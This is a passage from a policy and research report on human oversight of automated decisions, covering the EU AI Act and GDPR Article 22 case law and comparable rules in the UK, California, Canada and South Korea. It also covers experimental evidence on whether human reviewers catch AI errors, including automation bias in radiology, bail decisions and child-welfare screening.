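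Providers thus have an incentive to describe their products as aids to a human decision-maker. If the description holds, the provider avoids the design duties in Article 14 and the deployer need not appoint a trained overseer under Article 26. This exemption makes sense when a person forms an independent judgment, but when the person mostly follows the tool, it removes the safeguards in the very situation legislators wrote them for. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026) addresses compliance teams that have already decided the rules do not cover a tool, on the ground that it only sorts or prepares material and a person makes the decision. Secure Privacy sells compliance software and gives no figures, so this is only weak evidence that companies reason this way.

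The Act partly checks the incentive. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment, register the system in a public EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but removed two of the items the entry must contain. *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also treat the exemption as limited and dependent on the facts. Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless.

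### When the duties begin

Under the original AI Act, most high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026, and guides written before the change still give that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced it with the two later ones. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. According to its preamble, the postponement was due to late technical standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission had missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on classification. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that this delay helped speed the Omnibus's passage and that more than 110 businesses in the EU had lobbied for a two-year pause.

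The postponement covers the rules on classification, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 6, 13, 14, 26 and 27. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether an applicant could enforce it before then.

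Many existing systems will remain outside the rules even after the new dates. Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the Omnibus's preamble, this exemption covers the whole type and model. If the provider lawfully sells the first copy of its ranking tool in November 2027, it can still sell the unchanged tool in 2031 without meeting the requirements, and the employers who buy it need not assign overseers under Article 26. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but has no end date for those intended for private employers. A provider might hesitate to redesign an old tool to make oversight easier, because a significant change would bring it under the Act.

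### Guidelines and standards

The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* notes that national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines. Under Article 99, member states must also take them into account when they enforce the Act.

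These guidelines cover which systems are high-risk, not how people should oversee them. The amended Act requires separate guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which include human oversight, and on the deployer's duties in Article 26. It sets no date for them, though the preamble urges the Commission to have its support measures ready in good time.

The draft European standard EN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Following it would be voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from a German association for electrical engineering, described EN 18229-1 as still under development, with a plan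 to harmonise it under the AI Act. The standard is also planned to include measures for deployers and the competence that their overseers need. Without a harmonised standard, a provider has to work out what its system needs from the general wording of Article 14.

### What the text leaves open

Article 14 does not specify how effective oversight must be. The recruiter in the earlier example corrects three of the tool's ten errors but overturns four correct rankings, which leaves more errors than before. If "effectively overseen" refers to an opportunity, the provider may have complied, since the recruiter had the information and controls to do better. If it refers to a result, the oversight failed. The wording favours the first reading, because the article requires systems that people *can* oversee and oversight that *aims* to reduce risks. The second reading fits the purpose better, because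 applicants are not protected if nobody manages to use the opportunity. A court might choose a standard in between, such as whether ordinary recruiters, working under conditions the provider could foresee, would catch a reasonable share of the errors.

The Act also leaves unclear what would count as proof. The provider of a ranking tool assesses its own compliance, because among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor. VDE explains that the provider must verify the oversight measures as part of its risk management and assess them in the technical documentation. But Article 13 requires accuracy figures for the system alone, and neither it nor Article 14 requires figures for the recruiter and the tool together. The provider could therefore document that the override button works without measuring whether recruiters press it at the right moments.

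The employer's evidence has a similar weakness. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article by a consultant who prepares deployers for the Act, predicts that authorities will ask how an organisation used, monitored and logged each system. Logs can show that the recruiter opened an application for 20 seconds and approved the ranking, but not whether the recruiter gave it any thought.

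The same consultant often hears deployers dismiss these duties as "the vendor's job", and the Act makes this confusion understandable. Even VDE lists the overseer's skills and authority under both the provider's and the deployer's measures, although Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for choosing overseers. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports fairness, and among the main reasons they give are this division of duties and the lack of rules on how long oversight must last.

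Because the Act divides duties between provider and employer, the provider's instructions affect whether the quota of 200 rankings a day is lawful. If they require employers to allow five minutes per application, a recruiter could review at most 96 in eight hours, and the employer would breach Article 26 by demanding 200. If they don't cover workload, the employer can point to its freedom under the same article to organise its own resources. An authority would then have to argue that the "necessary support" every overseer must have includes enough time to read an application, which is a sensible reading even though the Act never mentions time.

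## When does the law count human involvement as meaningful?

The law generally counts human involvement as meaningful if the person has the authority and competence to change a decision and actually considers the relevant information before making it. European data protection authorities set out this test for Article 22 of the GDPR, and the rules in the United Kingdom and California resemble it. Article 22 has applied since May 2018, so a rejected job applicant can already rely on it, well before the AI Act's oversight duties begin.

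### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A decision has legal effects if it changes a person's rights or contractual status, for instance by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. Similarly significant effects are harder to define, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples, which Rijo quotes in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026): the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human ...". If the employer in the hiring example let its tool reject everyone below a certain rank, Article 22 would cover each rejection.

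Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, the organisation needs explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest.

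The contract exception can matter in recruitment. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced in 2018, gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. Automated sifting of irrelevant applications may then be necessary, because the employer has no other practical way to find suitable candidates. An employer with a few hundred applications would struggle to argue this, since its staff could read them.

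Because of the word "solely", Article 22 does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. The employer then needs none of the exceptions, and the applicant has no right under Article 22 to contest the result. If the law accepted merely clicking "approve" as human involvement, an employer that added a recruiter to do this would leave applicants with fewer rights than one that openly automated its rejections.

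### The authorities' test

The Working Party's guidelines, revised in February 2018 and endorsed by the EDPB that May, require oversight of the decision to be meaningful rather than "just a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

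A recruiter who sees only names and ranks would fail this test, and so would one who has the full application but approves the ranking without reading it.

Under the guidelines, organisations should record in their data protection impact assessments how much human involvement there is and at what stage it takes place. The guidelines do not bind the courts. They also set no minimum time for a review and do not require reviewers to catch any particular share of errors.

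The Working Party also read Article 22 as a prohibition, although the article's wording is a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. This reading matters to applicants who never learn that a machine rejected them, because a prohibition binds the employer even if the applicant doesn't know to invoke a right.

### When a score settles the decision

The EU Court of Justice adopted the same reading on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to repay. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

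The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly, to include acts that can affect a person in many ways, and relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not require SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

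The Court treated the decision as having been made earlier, when no human was involved, so it did not need to examine how carefully the bank's staff had reviewed the application. As well as arguing that the human review was token, people can now invoke Article 22 by arguing that the score had in effect settled the matter before the reviewer saw it.

Suppose the provider of the ranking tool runs it as an online service and sends employers a rank for each applicant. If employers almost never interview anyone in the bottom half, the provider's ranking could itself be a decision under Article 22. However, the court did not say in SCHUFA how much reliance counts as "strong". Recruiters who usually agree with an accurate tool are not necessarily deferring to it, but the court's reasoning may cover them anyway, because it depends on the score's role in practice. To rebut this argument, an employer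 would have to show that recruiters form their own view of each application, for instance by reading it before they see the rank.

Article 22 also affects how much an applicant can find out. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court explained this phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the customer failed an automated credit check.

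The Court required a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A company could meet this requirement by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result, but not by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that two more years of experience would have raised their rank from 40th to 12th. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied this guidance in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

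The explanation is meant to help people use their right to contest an automated decision, so it is most clearly available when no human was meaningfully involved. The AI Act's separate right to an explanation does not have this limit.

### Reviewing a match before acting on it

In a case about air passenger data (C-817/19), decided on 21 June 2022, the Court examined what reviewers themselves must do. An EU directive requires airlines to send booking data to national authorities, which automatically compare it with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive requires every match to be reviewed individually by non-automated means. It also forbids decisions that have adverse legal effects on a passenger if they are based on automated processing alone. The Belgian human rights organisation Ligue des droits humains challenged the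 national law that implemented these rules.

The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human review had found about five in six matches to be wrong. At that rate, if the system flagged 600 passengers, a good reviewer would clear about 500 of them, while one who deferred to the system would wrongly pass hundreds of people on to the police.

The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. States must give reviewers clear and precise rules and objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes, and whether the automated search was free of discrimination. Reviewers must document their work so that others can check its lawfulness. If the reviewers' conclusion differs from the system's result, the authorities must prefer the reviewers' conclusion.

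The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention. It might be impossible to work out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would undermine both the review and the passenger's chance to challenge the match in court. Even a competent and diligent reviewer may therefore need information that the system cannot supply.

These requirements come from the passenger data directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, not from Article 22, so they do not automatically apply to a private employer. But they are more detailed than the Working Party's test, because the Court specified what the reviewer needs in order to disagree with a machine. For the recruiter, the equivalent would be written job criteria and a record of why each applicant did or did not get an interview.

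### Reviewers at Uber

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team had investigated the signs, and that it closed an account only if two team members agreed. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement in 2021, but the appeal court found it little more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not shown the team members' qualifications and knowledge, and the team had not heard from the drivers before deciding.

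In companion rulings, the court ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to tell drivers more about automated decisions, including how the companies allocated rides.

Under the ruling on closed accounts, a second reviewer does not make the first one's involvement meaningful, especially if neither has heard the driver's side. The ruling also means that a company may have to prove the quality of its review, and that evidence of a procedure is not enough to do so.

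The Working Party's short test does not include hearing from the person affected. The importance of doing so probably depends on the decision. When a driver is flagged for fraud, there may be an innocent explanation that only the driver can give, whereas a recruiter who reads a job application at least has the applicant's own case in writing.

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations. The fine covered breaches of both Article 22 and the duty to inform people about the use of their data, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. It was the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*.

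The authority acted on complaints from 171 French drivers and examined Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said these decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". The timing matters because a review after a driver has lost access to work does not change how the company made the original decision.

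Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the software deactivated these accounts with no human review, and that Uber has appealed. The fine therefore shows that leaving people out can be costly, but it is less useful than the Amsterdam ruling for determining how good a review must be.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU data law. This package and the AI Act amendments that entered into force in July 2026 are both called the Digital Omnibus, but they are separate. The rewrite would have replaced the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions.

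The more practical change would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's recital, a passage in the preamble that explains the reasoning. The Commission wanted to make it legally certain that a company could automate a decision even if a human could also make it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company would have to choose the least intrusive.

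For the employer with a few hundred applications, this could remove the main obstacle to automatic rejection, which is that recruiters can read the applications themselves. It is not clear what "necessary" would then still require. The recital compares automated methods only with each other, not with a human.

In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) calls the point about contracts the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. Barczentewicz argues more generally that data protection authorities read the GDPR too broadly, and that lawmakers should settle such questions themselves. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. Both descriptions are plausible, because the change would make the rule clearer for companies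 and also more permissive.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has changed its position on the rewrite. Its draft of 20 February 2026 deleted the new Article 22 and the recital. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* and urged the Council not to reopen the question.

In May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) set out a new compromise with a rewritten Article 22 that kept the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. Barczentewicz explains that the clarification about contracts survived only in the recital, which can guide interpretation but is not binding as an article is. The draft also tasked the EDPB with specifying criteria for decisions under Article 22. The article still did not define meaningful human involvement, so the board's guidelines could matter more than the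 new wording.

On 21 October 2026, member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and that talks can start only once Parliament has adopted its own position. The package was still under negotiation in late November, when the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, said that simplification "does not mean deregulation", according to Duball in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. Until the EU adopts a change, the original Article 22 and the case law on it continue to apply.

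### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom has written "meaningful human involvement" into statute. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new articles, a decision is based solely on automated processing if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The government can also make regulations on what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

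The Act also reversed the default, so a British employer may now generally let a tool reject applicants automatically if the employer tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, remain more tightly restricted. If a recruiter's involvement is only token, the rejection can be unlawful in the EU, whereas in the UK the employer usually just owes the applicant these safeguards.

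In guidance on AI that predates the Act, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation instead of applying it routinely. They must have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They must also weigh up and interpret the recommendation, and consider all the available input data as well as additional factors. The last requirement goes slightly beyond the Working Party's wording. A recruiter who only checks whether the tool has read a CV correctly would not consider anything the tool left out.

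California's rules contain the most explicit definition. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant matters such as employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces a person if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

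The state's privacy regulator finalised these rules in July 2025, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027, as Rijo notes. If no human is involved in this sense, a business must notify people before it uses the technology, explain the logic on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. For example, a business need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses can therefore involve a competent person in every decision or offer one to those who object. The second option is cheaper, but it helps only people who realise that something went wrong and appeal.

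### Government systems and other AI laws

Rules for public authorities more often specify when a person must take part than what that person must do. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety.

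The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including operator training, suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies can waive a practice in some circumstances. The memorandum does not bind private employers, and it contains no test of the reviewer's authority or attention comparable to California's.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires more human involvement when a system's potential impact is greater. Federal institutions complete a questionnaire that assigns each system to one of four impact levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision, which makes the official's involvement constitutive in Baum and Laux's terms. This ensures that an official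 is involved but not that the official thinks about the case, although the directive also requires staff training.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening, to provide for human management and supervision. The Act does not define how good that supervision must be, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. A separate data protection law gives Koreans rights similar to those in Article 22. They can demand an explanation of a fully automated decision and, in some cases, refuse it.

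The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is broader still. It requires states to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks, and to provide effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects human rights. States can choose how to fulfil these obligations for private companies. The convention takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It binds only those that ratify it. An applicant in a dispute with an employer would need a national law that turned these general duties into specific rights.

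### Does the recruiter pass?

The tests share most of their elements. The table applies them to the recruiter who reviews 200 rankings in an eight-hour day.

| Element | Where it appears | What it means for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The Working Party, the ICO and California all require the power to change the decision. | The recruiter must be able to invite a low-ranked applicant without a manager's permission or a reprimand. |
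| Competence | The Working Party and the ICO require it, and California requires knowledge of how to interpret the output. The Amsterdam court asked about qualifications. | The recruiter must understand the job and know what a rank can and cannot show. |
| Information | The Working Party requires all relevant data. The ICO and California also require attention to information beyond the output. | The recruiter must have the full application, not just a name and a rank. |
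| Time | Neither the Working Party nor California names it, but nobody can consider the relevant data without it. | The quota allows an average of two minutes and 24 seconds per applicant. |
| Actual consideration | The Working Party and the ICO exclude token gestures, and California requires review and analysis. | The recruiter must read and weigh the application before approving the ranking. |

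If the recruiter has the authority, knowledge and information but needs five minutes per application, they can properly consider only 96 a day. The results of the other 104 would depend on the tool alone. The recruiter's involvement would be meaningful for the 96 but not for the rest, because Article 22 applies to each decision, not to the hiring process as a whole.

The employer could reduce the quota or hire a second recruiter. Otherwise it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 for the 104 decisions, and would have to offer those applicants the safeguards that exception requires. Rejected applicants would find it hard to tell which group they were in, because the same recruiter's name would appear on every letter.

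## Do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

People catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but in most experiments they also miss many and override correct recommendations. Reviewers usually make the results worse when the system is more accurate than they are. Exceptions include a group of child-welfare workers who often resisted erroneous risk scores and a minority of judges who improved on an algorithm's bail recommendations.

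### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes/no recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 20 errors and leaves 30. The same reviewer wrongly reverses 4% of the 950 right ones, which adds 38 errors, so the total rises from 50 to 68. If the reviewer wrongly reversed only 2% of the right ones, that would add 19 errors for a total of 49, one fewer than with no review.

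The general condition compares the errors a reviewer removes with the errors they add. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer reverses (the detection rate), and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer reverses (the false-override rate). Out of *N* recommendations, the reviewer removes *N* × *e* × *d* errors and adds *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

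*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020. The right side is 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038 for the first reviewer and 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 for the second. The condition also means that more than half of all overrides must be correct. The first reviewer is right in 20 of 58 overrides, and the second in 20 of 39.

This gets harder as the tool becomes more accurate. The table shows how few correct recommendations a reviewer may reverse if they catch 40% of the wrong ones.

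| Tool's error rate | Highest false-override rate at which review does no harm | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to reverse a wrong recommendation than a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 4 |
| 10% | 4.4% | 9 |
| 5% | 2.1% | 19 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 99 |

The condition treats all errors as equally harmful, but they seldom are. Failing to investigate the abuse of a child is worse than visiting a family unnecessarily. The first reviewer removes 20 errors and adds 38, so the review is still worthwhile if the errors removed would have done, on average, more than 1.9 times as much harm as those added. The condition also doesn't account for who suffers the errors, which matters for the Joint Research Centre's experiment on discrimination and the research on selective adherence that the next section covers. Finally, the condition holds only if reversing a wrong answer produces the right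 one, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one.

### People, systems and combinations of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output, as the recruiter in the hiring example does.

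On average, people working with a system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the system. When people were better than the system, adding the system improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the system was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

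Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people the same interface and an equally accurate system for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the system 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the system was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system. The results may differ because people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

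This is a problem for laws that rely on human oversight. An employer has most reason to buy a ranking tool when it judges applicants better than its recruiters do, which is also when a recruiter's corrections are most likely to make things worse. However, a reviewer who adds several trivial errors but prevents one disaster may still make the system safer, even though average accuracy falls. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the tasks and set-ups researchers choose may not represent how organisations use AI.

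People do not always benefit from access to a more capable system. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using conventional resources, either with or without a language model. According to a later review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians with access to the model must have either rejected much of its good advice or never obtained it.

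### When the advice is wrong

Experiments that deliberately include wrong advice measure detection more directly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

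Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI system's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell even among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures do not show how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have misjudged without any suggestion. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

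A smaller experiment, published in July 2026, tested a commercial AI tool for reading mammograms. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. When the tool had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

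When the tool had wrongly marked a healthy breast as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21%. One explanation is that a mark on the screen gives the reader something specific to examine and dismiss, while nothing draws attention to a cancer the tool has missed. Similarly, a recruiter will notice at the interview if a poor applicant was ranked near the top, but has nothing to distinguish a good applicant near the bottom from the others there.

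An AI system's false marks can mislead people with little experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI tool's annotations. When the tool marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without the annotations. The ratings of very experienced readers did not change.

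People outside medicine also tend to follow wrong advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw an AI model's suggestions adopted 77.0% of the right ones and 61.0% of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But at these rates, reviewers of yes/no recommendations would reduce errors only if the tool was wrong more than 37% of the time. Even when participants rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer in only 28.9% of cases.

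A reviewer can also say they are unsure and pass the case to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which most of the advice was wrong. Having the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment. When nothing was at stake, people with the advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. Paying people for accuracy made them override the advice more often, but much of the effect remained.

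### How often staff override in practice

Participants in experiments know that someone is studying their judgment, while staff have other concerns, such as their workload and what their manager will think of an override.

In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help a job centre could offer them. A computer calculated the profile from an interview, and the employee who conducted it could change the result. Employees did so in 0.58% of cases, according to government figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. Critics attributed the low rate to employees' lack of time, fear of superiors and belief that the computer was objective. After a constitutional ruling in 2018 on the legal basis for collecting the data, the government abolished the profiling in 2019.

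A low override rate limits how many errors reviewers could have caught. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, employees who changed 0.58% of all profiles could have corrected at most 12% of the errors.

The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because of what could happen to them if its recommendation later proves correct. This fear of superiors can be rational, because an employee who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the system.

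American bail judges override much more often, but that does not make them better reviewers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

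These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the cases of judges who released nearly everyone below a given risk score showed how often such defendants misbehaved, including those whom stricter judges would have detained. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from these cases to estimate the results of following the algorithm alone. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges would not look less skilled just because they released more people.

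The judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, so the results are weak evidence of what a judge could learn by listening to the defendant.

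### The screeners who resisted wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to score the risk to the children from 1 to 20. A technical fault, discovered later, fed the tool some wrong data, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low.

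*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions with the scores they should have seen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The two rates would have been the same if workers had followed the displayed score blindly. Their suspicions were often justified, since more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families in this range.

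The workers were less successful at overriding scores that were too high. When a score was above a certain threshold, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They still investigated 57% of the families whose scores were above the threshold only because of the fault, not much below the 66% for all families above it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured errors against the tool's own corrected score, which could also be wrong about a family. Most of the faulty scores were close to the corrected ones. But the staff in the study were trained, made real decisions about children, and did not know anyone would later test them on the tool's errors.

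Early evidence on language models in ordinary medical work is also somewhat encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial that compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. The two sets of notes were almost statistically indistinguishable, which suggests that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. The comparison does not show whether they would have noticed an incorrect assessment.

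### Why reviewers miss errors

As Koulu noted, Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor machines well. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms and aircraft, gives one reason: research had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour.

The ten mammography readers may have shown a similar lapse. Eye tracking showed that when the tool had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on parts of the image slightly less often than they had unaided (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47), and for slightly less time each. These differences are much smaller than the drop in detection, so looking less can explain only part of that drop.

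Operators also lose skills they do not use, as Muller warned. Bainbridge pointed out that they take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Operators who had once run the plant by hand could still rely on those skills, but their successors would never have learned them. The Allegheny workers had likewise learned to assess families before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether new staff would resist wrong scores equally well. A 2026 review, *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, raises the same concern about trainee doctors, though its evidence is largely surveys and opinion pieces.

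People also find fewer errors when they expect fewer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the experiment with 27 radiologists, almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so radiologists who use a tool that rarely errs might catch an even smaller share of its mistakes.

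Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. The problem gets worse as a tool improves, because reviewers get less practice and expect fewer errors, yet must make fewer false overrides for their review to break even.

### Explanations that persuade

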